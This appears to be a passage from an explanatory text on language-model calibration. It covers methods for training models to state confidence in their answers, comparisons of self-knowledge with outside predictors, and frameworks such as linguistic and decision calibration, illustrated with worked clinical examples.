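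*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested models on questions they answered as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence in that band averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same band, and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. It also gave more answers a confidence below 90%, though not always accurately. In the clean condition, 20 such answers had an average confidence of 86%, but only 13 were right. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be far wider on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave itself an average chance of 62% on 87 open mathematical conjectures and solved 10% of them, though it still ranked them with an AUROC of 0.714.

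## How can a model learn from graded answers to state its confidence?

Many models are overconfident on hard questions when asked to state their confidence as a number, so researchers also train models to predict their own mistakes. Researchers start with questions whose answers are known. The model answers each one, a person or program grades the answer as right or wrong, and the researchers train the model on confidence targets derived from the grades. This training aims to improve the model's estimates of whether its answers are right, not necessarily the answers themselves.

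A grade is either 0 or 1, so it doesn't directly provide the probability a model should learn to state, such as a 70% chance of being correct. Researchers can train directly on the grades, using a scoring rule that gives the best expected score when the stated probability matches the model's actual chance of being correct. Or they can first estimate that chance, from the model's accuracy on similar questions or from how often it repeats an answer when asked again, and train the model to state the estimate.

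### Training directly on the grades

Suppose a predictor can't tell 100 answers apart, so it must give them all the same probability. If 70 of them are right, 70% gets the lowest average penalty under a strictly proper score such as the logarithmic score. The predictor therefore learns to output 70%, even though every grade in its training data is 0 or 1. Kadavath and colleagues relied on this when they trained models to predict P(IK).

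This works when the predictor outputs a probability directly, but not when the model writes the number as text. Suppose the training examples say "100%" after right answers and "0%" after wrong ones. For answers that are right 70% of the time, the model learns to write "100%" with probability 0.7 and "0%" with probability 0.3. A user who always gets the most likely text would see "100%" for all of these answers.

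*Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) avoided the problem by separating the prediction from the wording. The researchers used BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters that answered only 4.8% of its TriviaQA test questions correctly. It answered 50,000 other trivia questions, and a program graded each response by checking whether it contained an accepted answer. The researchers then trained a small network, the calibrator, to predict the grades from the chatbot's internal activations.

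They also fine-tuned the chatbot to reword an answer confidently or doubtfully when given a special control token. At first this often changed the answer as well as its tone, and only 57% of the chatbot's right answers stayed right when it reworded them confidently. A second round of fine-tuning, in which the chatbot saw its original answer, raised this to 88%. In the finished system, the chatbot uses confident wording if the calibrator's probability is above 0.375 and doubtful wording otherwise. Asked what type of animal a frogmouth is, it replied, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish." (It is a bird.)

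The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, but the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72 out of 3,793, so the number of answers that were both confident and right fell from about 145 to 28. The calibrator's ECE of 0.018 doesn't show that it can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a predictor that gave every answer a 4.8% chance of being right would have an ECE near 0. The logarithmic score is more informative. The calibrator's was 0.165, against about 0.19 for that constant prediction, so it had learned a little about individual answers.

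Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, kept the confidence as a probability instead of turning it into words. Their best method is essentially P(True) with training. They train the model to judge whether its own answers are correct and use the probability it assigns to "yes" as its confidence. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

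They trained LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat versions of all three on about 20,000 graded answers from a collection of 16 datasets. The main test was MMLU, both in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options, where another language model graded the answers. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the untrained methods, which included asking for a verdict and comparing ten samples. Training on more answers helped further, but the gains shrank after about 5,000.

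A penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions greatly improved calibration, reducing average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108, while AUROC hardly changed (0.702 without the penalty and 0.716 with it). The penalty likely helps because a large network can tell its training examples apart, so it can memorize which answers were right and push probabilities towards 0 or 1, instead of assigning 0.7 to similar answers that are right 70% of the time.

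### Using accuracy on similar questions

Lin and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to write out its confidence, so they needed a percentage for each training example. They built a set of arithmetic questions called CalibratedMath, with 21 tasks divided into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the number format. For each sub-task in the training set, they had GPT-3 answer 100 questions and used its accuracy as the label for all 100. If it got 19 right, they labeled all 100 answers "19%", including the 19 correct ones.

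This gave about 10,000 examples with sensible average labels, but some individual labels were poor. Lin and colleagues point out that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplication. The method also needs questions that come in groups of known difficulty, which are easy to generate in arithmetic but much harder to find in fields such as medicine.

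The researchers trained the model mostly on addition and subtraction, then tested it on multiplication and division and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. They compared the model's written percentage with a True/False probability trained on the individual grades, the untrained probability of the answer's tokens, and a constant probability chosen to fit the training set best. Their calibration error resembles ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

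| Method | Brier, several right answers | Calibration error, several right answers | Brier, multiply and divide | Calibration error, multiply and divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written percentage | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Trained True/False probability | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Token probability, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

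The written percentage did by far the best on questions with several right answers. GPT-3 found these much easier than the training questions, with a median accuracy of 65% against 21%, so the model had to raise its confidence, which it did, but not by enough. On multiplication and division, the written percentage had a Brier score no better than the constant's and a calibration error more than twice the constant's. Lin and colleagues note that these questions were close in difficulty to the training set, which favours a constant.

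Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 had learned only that big numbers are hard by fitting a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. In this separate comparison, the simple model's Brier score was nearly as good as that of GPT-3's written confidence on questions with several right answers (0.297 against 0.290), but clearly worse on multiplication and division (0.177 against 0.127). GPT-3 also became almost as well calibrated from 50 examples in its prompt as from fine-tuning. Because 50 examples cover few of the possible questions, the researchers think GPT-3 already had information about its likely errors and mainly had to learn how to express it.

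### Using agreement among repeated answers

Repeated sampling gives each question its own estimate, so an easy multiplication no longer gets the same label as the hard ones. But a model can repeat the same mistake, so agreement among its answers doesn't guarantee that they are right. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the grades to convert agreement into a probability of being right.

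Suppose the model answers a question 100 times, choosing C in 80 samples and B in 20. Suppose also that, across all the graded questions, answers with 80% agreement are right 55% of the time and answers with 20% agreement are right 10% of the time. C then gets a target of 55% and B a target of 10%. The researchers calculate these targets with isotonic regression, the method of merging neighbouring groups that Dimitriadis and colleagues use to draw reliability diagrams. They then divide the probability range into five equal bins and assign each a phrase, so the training examples read "C (medium confidence)" and "B (very low confidence)". After fine-tuning on these examples, the model gives an answer and a confidence phrase in a single response.

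The researchers tested this on Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, with 20,000 training questions each from MMLU and SocialIQA, whose questions cover everyday social situations. The table compares the trained phrases with semantic clustering, which groups 20 fresh samples by meaning, and with asking the untrained model for its confidence.

| Model and test | AUROC, trained phrase | AUROC, 20 samples | AUROC, asking | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, asking |
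|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.646 | 0.548 | 53.2% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3B, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.601 | 0.545 | 65.3% | 68.5% |
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.587 | 60.1% | 63.7% |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.603 | 0.539 | 71.2% | 72.1% |

The trained phrases separate right from wrong answers best in every row. The conversion step matters a lot, since training Llama on raw agreement rates gave an AUROC of only 0.680 on SocialIQA. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so the gain probably comes from spreading the answers more usefully over the five phrases.

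Accuracy fell in every row compared with asking, by eight percentage points for Llama on MMLU. One reason may be that the model has to see some wrong answers in training to learn when to write "very low confidence", and it can learn to give those answers too. In an experiment with Instruct-T5, a smaller model, allowing up to three wrong answers per question instead of none raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%. Hager and colleagues allowed at most one wrong answer per question in their main experiments.

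### The model's own words, a probe or a separate model

Training the model to state its confidence as a phrase or percentage is most convenient for users, who get it with the answer for almost no extra computation. But this training changes the model that writes the answers, which can make the answers worse.

A probe on the model's internal activations doesn't change the model's answers. It is often a single linear layer, so it takes little compute to train and run, but using it requires access to the activations. Kapoor and colleagues found that a probe on the final layer beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice MMLU but struggled on open-ended questions, where training with LoRA and a prompt worked better. The LoRA method also transferred better. When trained only on multiple-choice questions, it did better on open-ended questions than a probe trained on open-ended questions.

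A separate model can judge answers from a closed system, since it needs only the text and some grades. But it has to run on every answer, and if it is large, this can take as much compute as answering. The LoRA method takes a similar amount of extra compute, because it answers with the original weights and judges with the adapted ones. Kapoor and colleagues would prefer one model that both answers and judges, but they expect this to be hard to train because the correct grades would keep changing as the model's answers changed.

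Which of these is best depends partly on whether a model's activations hold information about its own correctness that the text doesn't. If they do, a separate model that reads only the question and answer should be at a disadvantage.

### Can an outsider predict a model's mistakes just as well?

Early evidence suggested that one model can learn to predict whether another model's answers are correct. Mielke and colleagues replaced their calibrator with BERT, a small language model that read the questions and BlenderBot's answers but not its activations. BERT's logarithmic score was 0.164, about the same as the original calibrator's 0.165. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's correctness better than LLaMA-2 did.

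An outside predictor could succeed by learning which topics a model is bad at, without checking any answers. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in their training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so only the questions could help predict the grades. The resulting predictor did about as well as a probe, but much worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. Topic difficulty therefore explains a good part of the performance, and the rest comes from judging the answer.

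Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama 3 70B's correctness better than Llama did when both models could see Llama's answers. This was probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. The researchers then hid the answers to remove that advantage. Llama predicted whether it would get an MMLU question right with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen did so with 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU right and predicting success every time would be about as accurate.

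Their stronger result, a practical one, came from training a single Qwen3 8B model on the graded answers of eight models, identifying the model that gave each answer. They compared this general predictor with eight specific ones, each trained on about 10,000 graded answers from one model. The general predictor had a higher AUROC than the specific one for answers from Llama 3.1 8B (0.890 against 0.857) and Gemma 3 27B (0.865 against 0.811). ECE stayed below 0.03 for both. The general predictor was trained on eight times as many graded answers as each specific one, which may account for some of its lead, but the extra answers came from other models and still helped.

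The predictor also worked on Qwen3 32B, a model missing from its training data. Its ECE was 0.029, against 0.073 for Qwen3 32B's own token-based confidence. The predictor transferred less well to new sets of questions. Xiao and colleagues found that it needed recalibration on about 5% of a new set to match the ECE of a predictor trained on that set.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide private knowledge because models tend to fail on the same questions. Their three models, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, agreed in being right or wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Gemma's activations predict its own failures, they therefore also predict Llama's fairly well, even if Llama has information about itself that Gemma lacks.

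The researchers trained linear probes to predict each model's correctness from activations at the end of the question, before any answer was generated. Some probes used the model's own activations and others used another model's. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no consistent advantage. The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions in this subset, the model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. On mathematical questions, they still had no advantage.

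The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth. Ashuach and colleagues connect this with memory retrieval, because whether a model has stored a fact depends on its own training, while any model can estimate the difficulty of a maths problem from its text. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similarly small model-specific signal on trivia questions that only one of two models could answer.

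Models seem to have some private knowledge of their own correctness, at least on factual questions, but it adds little to ordinary predictions. The advantage appears on the roughly one-fifth of factual questions where two models differ, and a user can't identify those in advance. The test may also exaggerate the advantage, because signs that the other model will succeed are misleading on exactly these questions. When choosing a predictor, a more capable outside model or a larger record of graded answers will often matter more than access to the model's activations.

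### When there are too few wrong answers

All these methods need wrong answers to learn from. If a model gets 99 of 100 training questions right, a predictor can do well on them by always giving a high probability, but it will be overconfident on harder questions. Harder questions are expensive to write. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) puts the cost of GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, at around $120,000. Questions may also stop being useful once they enter a model's training data. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, the trained confidence phrases beat calibrated token probabilities for a model that hadn't seen the questions (AUROC 0.751 against 0.667), but not for one that had (0.873 against 0.892).

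In the 2026 proposal, researchers damage a copy of the model so that it becomes unsure about easy questions. They train a probe on the copy's activations and the grades of its answers, then use the probe on the original model. This can work only if the copy's activations when it is unsure about easy questions resemble the original's when it is unsure about hard ones.

They damaged the copies in two ways. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network, here in its attention layers. Unlearning runs training in reverse on selected questions, which makes the model less likely to give the right answers. The damage must be enough to produce uncertainty without making the copy unlike the original. Since the method assumes that no hard questions are available for tuning, the researchers chose the amount of damage that made the probe's predictions on easy questions vary the most.

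The probes were trained on 1,000 easy science and common-sense questions, on which all the models scored above 90%. The table shows their results on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when they read the activations after the answer. The ordinary probe was trained on the undamaged model.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Brier, ordinary | Brier, dropout | Brier, unlearning | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, dropout |
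|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 24.7% | 0.494 | 0.227 | 0.320 | 0.685 | 0.624 |
| Phi-4, GPQA | 55.1% | 0.396 | 0.292 | 0.323 | 0.591 | 0.574 |
| Gemma 3 12B, GPQA | 32.3% | 0.598 | 0.531 | 0.330 | 0.486 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 36.6% | 0.423 | 0.219 | 0.281 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| Phi-4, MMLU-Pro | 68.0% | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.683 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU-Pro | 52.6% | 0.387 | 0.301 | 0.269 | 0.732 | 0.694 |

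Both kinds of damage improved the Brier score in every row, mostly through better calibration. For example, dropout cut Llama's ECE on MMLU-Pro from 0.455 to 0.100, but its AUROC fell slightly. The probes became less overconfident but no better at picking out wrong answers. Hager and colleagues compare the effect to recalibrating a model afterwards, but without the need for hard questions.

The improvement is large partly because the ordinary probes were so bad. Even the dropout probe did worse in three of the six rows than always saying 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. On ARC-Easy, a set of easy grade-school science questions, dropout worsened the Brier score in five of six comparisons, which included probes that read the activations before the answer. Unlearning matched or improved the score in five of six, so it may suit a model that rarely gets hard questions, although it takes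 more computation.

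## What does calibration mean for a text that makes many claims?

Every method so far needs an answer that somebody can grade, but people also ask language models for longer texts, such as a summary of a patient's case or a biography. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, print a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne that one of their models wrote. It gives a 75% chance that Byrne was a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren and a 90% chance that he won several design awards. It is also uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. (He was born in South Africa.)

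A text that makes many claims has no single answer to grade, so it has no correctness label or confidence of its own. A grader could mark the whole text correct only if every claim is right, but few long texts would pass. Ten independent claims that are each 95% likely to be right have about a 60% chance of all being right, and readers can't tell from that figure which claim to check.

Another option is to grade each claim separately. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a way to train models to express uncertainty about each "atomic" claim, because one confidence for a whole response can't show which parts are doubtful. But a plain count gives Byrne's birthplace the same weight as the safe statement that he was an engineer, so a model can raise its average by adding safe claims. Band and colleagues saw a similar effect when they graded biographies claim by claim. Their models made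 more claims that were imprecise but true, which counted towards accuracy.

Their definition of calibration depends on the predictions someone can make after reading the text, so it doesn't require anyone to divide the text into claims.

### From a text to a forecast

A user sends a model a query and gets a text back. Later the user faces a question that the text may help with, and uses the text to predict the answer. The table follows one of the examples that Band and colleagues print. (The letter $q$ stood for confidence in earlier formulas, but here it is the query.)

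| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | Query | Write a paragraph about the gene most often mutated in Tay-Sachs disease |
| $z$ | Text the model writes | A paragraph giving the gene HEXA a 70% chance and GAA a 30% chance |
| $x$ | Later question | Which gene is most often mutated in Tay-Sachs disease? |
| $y$ | True answer | HEXA |
| $f$ | Reader | The person or model that reads the paragraph and predicts the answer |
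| $f(x,z)$ | Forecast | HEXA 70%, GAA 30% |

The reader is a function that takes a question and a text and returns a probability for each possible answer. In principle, any string of words is a possible answer, so Band and colleagues split reading into two steps. The reader first lists the text's answers to the question, then gives each a probability. All other answers get 0. If the text gives no answer, Band and colleagues count this in their evaluation as a wrong answer with 100% confidence.

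The mathematics also assumes that once we know the question, the query and the text tell us nothing more about the true answer. This is harmless for a settled fact, such as which gene causes Tay-Sachs disease. In a clinic, though, the question must identify the patient. "What is the diagnosis?" has different answers for different patients, so the assumption fails if only the query contains the patient's details.

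### The definition and its three versions

A model is linguistically calibrated for a reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated over all the questions, answers and texts that come up. This turns a problem about paragraphs into one about probabilities for answers. Such probabilities can be calibrated in several ways, and Band and colleagues define a version of linguistic calibration for each of three. Suppose the possible answers are A, B and C, and a reader's forecast gives them 60%, 30% and 10%.

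Distribution calibration concerns the whole forecast. Among all the cases in which the reader makes exactly this forecast, A must be right in 60%, B in 30% and C in 10%. With $\mathbf{1}_y$ for the list that has a 1 at the true answer and 0 everywhere else, the condition for every possible forecast $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_y \mid f(x,z) = p\right] = p$$

Classwise calibration takes one answer at a time. Among all the cases in which B gets 30%, however the reader divides the other 70%, B must be right in 30%. For every answer $c$ and probability $\beta$,

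$$\Pr\left(y = c \mid f(x,z)_c = \beta\right) = \beta$$

Confidence calibration concerns only the most probable answer. Among all the cases in which the reader's top answer gets 60%, whichever answer that is, it must be right in 60%:

$$\Pr\left(y = \arg\max_c f(x,z)_c \;\middle|\; \max_c f(x,z)_c = \beta\right) = \beta$$

Distribution calibration implies the other two. Confidence calibration puts no condition on how the reader divides the remaining 40%.

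For a text with a single claim, the definition reduces to the familiar one. Suppose the query is the question itself and the text is "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles." The reader lists one answer and gives it a probability, say 40%. The correctness label records whether Los Angeles matches the accepted answer, so confidence calibration requires that answers given 40% are right 40% of the time. Mielke and colleagues used "linguistic calibration" in this sense when they trained their trivia chatbot.

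### Scoring a text by its reader's forecast

Because the definition concerns forecasts, a proper scoring rule can score the text. Band and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the true answer:

$$R(f(x,z), y) = \log f(x,z)_y$$

This is the logarithmic score from before with the sign reversed, so higher is better. The Tay-Sachs paragraph scores log 0.7, or about −0.36. A paragraph that gave HEXA a 95% probability would have scored about −0.05.

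To see which forecast gets the best average score, suppose that the answers are right with probabilities $r_y$ and the reader forecasts $f_y$. The expected score splits into two parts:

$$\sum_y r_y \log f_y = \underbrace{\sum_y r_y \log r_y}_{\text{fixed by } r} - \underbrace{\sum_y r_y \log \frac{r_y}{f_y}}_{\text{zero only if } f = r}$$

The reader's forecast affects only the last sum, which is never negative, so the expected score is highest when the forecast equals the true probabilities.

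For a settled fact, the true probabilities are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. Taken literally, this means the best possible model always makes its reader completely certain of the right answer. Such a model is calibrated because it is always right, and it never hedges. This leaves the question of why this score would teach a model to write "70%".

A predictor can learn to output 70% from grades of 0 and 1 because it has to treat cases alike if it can't tell them apart, and the same reason applies here. If there are 100 patients whose cases the model can't distinguish, 60 with condition A and 40 with condition B, the formula applies again, with $r$ now standing for the shares within the group.

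| Forecast the text produces | Average score over the 100 patients |
|---|---|
| A 60%, B 40% | −0.67 |
| A 50%, B 50% | −0.69 |
| A 99%, B 1% | −1.85 |
| A 100% | −∞ |

The 60/40 text scores best. If the model writes this way for every group of cases it can't tell apart, the reader's forecasts are calibrated. A model that learns to tell more of the cases apart can score higher, up to 0 for full knowledge, so the score rewards both knowledge and honest hedging. The argument doesn't apply to questions whose answers the model memorized in training, because certainty scores best on those. It also covers only the exact optimum. Band and colleagues point out that a model close to the optimum isn't guaranteed to have classwise or confidence calibration, although experience with ordinary classifiers suggests that it will usually be close to calibrated.

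The two-step reader creates a loophole if it assigns each listed answer a probability separately, because the total can then exceed 100%. A text that led it to give 100% to A and 100% to B would score log 1 = 0 whichever was right. Band and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, $\lambda\,|1 - \sum_c f(x,z)_c|$, and prove that any $\lambda$ above 1 makes the score strictly proper again. In the example, giving both conditions 100% now scores below −1, which is worse than the −0.67 for an honest forecast.

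### Why the most likely condition may be the wrong one to treat

Band and colleagues would ideally have rewarded a model based on how its users' decisions turned out, but it is difficult to trace a text to those decisions and their results. They instead rely on a connection between calibrated forecasts and good decisions.

Suppose a clinical note leads a doctor to assign a 60% probability to condition A and 40% to condition B. Treating for A causes no harm if the patient has A, but it causes 10 units of harm if the patient has B, because B gets worse without treatment. Treating for B causes 2 units of harm if the patient has A and none if the patient has B.

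| Treatment | Cost if A | Cost if B | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| For B | 2 | 0 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 |

The doctor should treat for B, although A is more likely. If the doctor reads only that the patient has A and believes it, they will treat for A and expect no cost. Over 100 such patients, treating everyone for A would cost 400, because 40 of them have B, while treating everyone for B would cost 120.

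A note that gave only a 60% probability for A would not be enough either. The doctor also needs to know what the alternatives are and how likely each one is. If the other 40% were a mild condition that needs no treatment, treating for A might be the better choice. Band and colleagues also think abstaining is a poor response to uncertainty, because a model that declines to answer gives the doctor neither the alternatives nor their probabilities.

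### Decision calibration and its two guarantees

The doctor computed the expected loss of 1.2 from the forecast alone. If the forecast can't be trusted, the actual average loss for patients like this may be different. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) define this kind of trust in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*. They consider a provider that sells predictions to many hospitals without knowing how much each hospital loses from its mistakes.

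Let $L(d, y)$ be the loss from decision $d$ when the true answer is $y$, and let a decision rule $\delta$ be any fixed way of turning a forecast into a decision. A forecaster is decision calibrated for a family of losses if, for every loss in the family and every rule that is optimal for some loss in it,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\delta(f), \hat{y})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[L(\delta(f), y)\right]$$

The left side is the loss that the user expects, because $\hat{y}$ is an imaginary answer that we draw from the forecast. The right side uses the real answer, $y$, so it is the loss that the user actually gets on average.

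Accurate loss estimation, one of the two guarantees, is the equation applied to the rule that minimizes the user's own expected loss. It lets a hospital predict its average loss before learning any outcomes, which matters because the hospital may never learn some of them.

The other guarantee is called no regret. It means that no other rule in the set would have given the user a lower average loss than simply trusting the forecast. Write $\delta_L$ for the rule that trusts the forecast and $\delta'$ for a rival. Then

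$$\text{real loss of } \delta_L = \text{expected loss of } \delta_L \le \text{expected loss of } \delta' = \text{real loss of } \delta'$$

Both equalities come from decision calibration. The inequality holds because $\delta_L$ picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast. In the example, a doctor with decision-calibrated forecasts gains nothing by treating every 60% as if it were 90%.

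The guarantees hold only on average over many patients, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital can't use them to promise any individual patient a low expected loss. They also cover only decisions based on the forecast alone, so they don't apply to a doctor who combines the forecast with a scan. And a forecaster who gives every patient the overall rate of each condition satisfies both guarantees, just as Forecaster A had a perfect ECE. No regret means that the user is making the best use of the forecast, which may contain very little information.

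### Does confidence calibration protect the doctor?

Each version of calibration corresponds to a family of loss functions, and its guarantees hold for a user only if the user's loss function belongs to that family. Zhao and colleagues prove this correspondence for ordinary classifiers, and Band and colleagues extend it to readers of generated text.

| Version | Losses it covers |
|---|---|
| Distribution | Every loss |
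| Classwise | Deciding whether one particular answer is true, false or too uncertain to call, with different costs for false positives and false negatives |
| Confidence | Giving an answer or saying "I don't know", where every wrong answer costs 1 and not answering costs a fixed amount up to 1 |

In their experiments, Band and colleagues measure confidence calibration by computing an ECE from the probability the reader gives their top answer. They describe it as a proxy for how well users would decide. They couldn't use the log score instead, because readers sometimes give the true answer a probability of 0, which makes the average infinite.

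The doctor's losses are not in the confidence family, because treating for A by mistake has five times the loss of treating for B by mistake. To see whether this matters, suppose there are 200 clinical notes, each for a different patient. For 100 of them, the forecast is A 90% and B 10%, but only 80 of the patients have A. For the other 100, the forecast is A 10% and B 90%, and all the patients have B. The top answer always has a probability of 90% and is right for 180 of the 200 patients, so confidence calibration is perfect and ECE is 0.

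| Patients | Doctor treats for | Cost the doctor expects | Real cost | Real cost if all get treatment for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a forecast of 90% A | A | 100 | 200 | 160 |
| 100 with a forecast of 90% B | B | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All 200 | | 120 | 200 | 160 |

Both guarantees fail, because the real cost is two-thirds higher than the doctor expected and the doctor would have done better to ignore the notes and treat everyone for B. With these costs, treating for A is worthwhile only if the probability of A is above five in six, or about 83%. The forecasts of 90% are above this threshold, but the real frequency of 80% is below it. ECE doesn't detect the problem because it pools the two groups, so too much confidence in A cancels out too little confidence in B.

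The same forecasts are adequate for the decisions that confidence calibration covers. If a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and "I don't know" has a loss of 0.3, the doctor names the top condition for all 200 patients, expects 20 mistakes and makes 20. A low reader ECE is therefore good evidence for someone deciding which answers to believe, but much weaker evidence when some mistakes are worse than others.

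Checking classwise calibration would have revealed the error, because A is correct in only 80% of the cases where the model assigns it 90%. When there are only two possible answers, classwise and distribution calibration are equivalent, and either is enough for every loss. With more than two, a decision can depend on several probabilities at once, so classwise calibration is no longer enough for every loss.

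Distribution calibration is impractical to check for free text because it requires enough cases of every distinct forecast. Most users choose between only a few actions, so Zhao and colleagues propose a weaker requirement: calibration for every loss with at most a given number of actions. Their algorithm looks for the division of forecasts among actions that makes predictions and outcomes differ most. It then shifts the forecasts in each part by the average difference, and repeats until no large difference remains. The number of cases required grows only polynomially with the number of actions and answers.

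They tested this on a neural network that sorts images of skin lesions into seven categories with about 90% accuracy. In the test, a hospital had to decide whether to treat each lesion, and leaving a malignant one untreated carried a much larger loss than treating a harmless one. Before recalibration, the actual loss was generally much greater than the hospital would have expected from the predictions. Afterwards, the two nearly matched. The improvement was smaller on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image categories, and a paragraph can support far more than 1,000 answers.

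### Calibrated for whom?

Whether a model is calibrated depends on the reader, because two people can interpret the same words differently. If claims that a model calls "likely" turn out right 75% of the time, a reader who takes "likely" to mean 75% is calibrated, while one who takes it to mean 90% is overconfident by 15 points. For their test on biographies, Band and colleagues used a published study of how people interpret such phrases, which put "possible" at 30%, "good chance" at 65% and "likely" at 75%.

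Percentages leave less room for interpretation, but calibration still depends on the reader. A reader who distrusts language models might treat every 90% as 70%. To be calibrated for this reader, a model must write "90%" next to answers that are right 70% of the time. Anyone who took its numbers literally would then be overconfident.

The readers in the experiments were unusually cooperative. Band and colleagues told the human readers and Claude 2.0, which simulated a reader, to ignore what they already knew about the answer. They also asked the human readers to interpret the texts literally. Of the 117 crowdworkers who took a first test, 32 passed, and the researchers kept the best 15 after a second test. They later dropped five whose readings no longer agreed well with Claude's.

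On a 5% sample of the fully trained model's texts, different people's estimates of the confidence expressed in the same text had a correlation of 0.89. The correlation between people's estimates and Claude's was only 0.63, even though many of the confidence statements were plain percentages and the researchers had removed the people who agreed with Claude least. Ordinary readers, with their own knowledge and no instructions, would probably vary more.

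Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, include this variation in the definition. They represent a phrase such as "I believe" or "probably" by a distribution over the probabilities that different people might take it to mean. Their method then rewrites a model's answer so that its wording matches a calibrated confidence. Using a distribution makes the target less dependent on one reader, although a phrase that is right for the average reader can still mislead an individual.

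### Which questions come up later?

Calibration also depends on which questions are asked. The proof that linguistic calibration leads to good decisions assumes that the training questions come from the same distribution as the ones users later face. Band and colleagues had no such questions, so they used trivia questions and turned each into a request for a paragraph on its subject. They suggest that a more representative set of questions would help.

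This method pairs each paragraph with one question, and claims that have no bearing on that question don't affect the score. The Tay-Sachs paragraph also contains the false claim that GAA encodes the enzyme beta-glucuronidase (it encodes acid alpha-glucosidase). This error doesn't change the score because the question was about which gene is mutated, but it would be the only claim that mattered to a reader who wanted to know about the enzyme.

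If the questions are realistic, this approach gives the most weight to the claims people rely on most often, which grading every claim equally can't do. But the weights are only as good as the questions, and training on one question per paragraph directly rewards a model for being careful only about the main point.

### Calibration without a reader

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, also start from decision theory, but their method doesn't require a reader or a later question. They assume we can measure a response's usefulness by comparing it with a true response. For a translation, the measure could be how much its wording overlaps with a reference translation. For a question, another language model could rate whether the response is consistent with the accepted answer.

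A response's average similarity to the model's other samples then gives its expected usefulness. Suppose that a response has an average similarity of 0.8 to ten other samples. If the model's distribution were accurate, the response should also have a similarity of about 0.8 to the truth. The model is calibrated if, at every level of expected usefulness, the average actual usefulness is the same. A reliability diagram can plot the two against each other, and an ECE can summarize the gap between them. The ordinary ECE is the special case in which a response is either right or wrong.

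This avoids a weakness of semantic entropy, which groups samples that imply each other. A model may give the same answer in every sample but support it with different facts each time. Few of the samples then imply each other, so semantic entropy is high even though the answer stays the same. A similarity measure that compares only the answers would not count this variation as uncertainty.

It also works for tasks where answers aren't simply right or wrong, such as translation. Wang and Holmes found an average calibration error of 0.083 for GPT-4o and 0.303 for Gemini 1.5 Pro when translating from English into Kurdish and Tamil. On short questions, they found that instruction tuning harmed the calibration of Llama 3.1 70B much less than Tian and colleagues' work on token probabilities would suggest, except on TruthfulQA. Some of the damage that researchers had seen may therefore have been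 to calibration over wording rather than meaning.

Wang and Holmes say their framework generalizes Band and colleagues' setup, since a known reader and a known loss together define how useful a text is. But someone has to choose that measure in advance, and the result is one number for the whole response. The doctor could learn that a note is expected to be 80% as useful as a perfect one without learning that the doubt is between A and B. Wang and Holmes also told the models to answer questions in a single line, so their question-answering experiments don't test paragraph-length answers. Band and colleagues set the harder task of putting the uncertainty in the text itself, where users with different losses can apply it to their own decisions.

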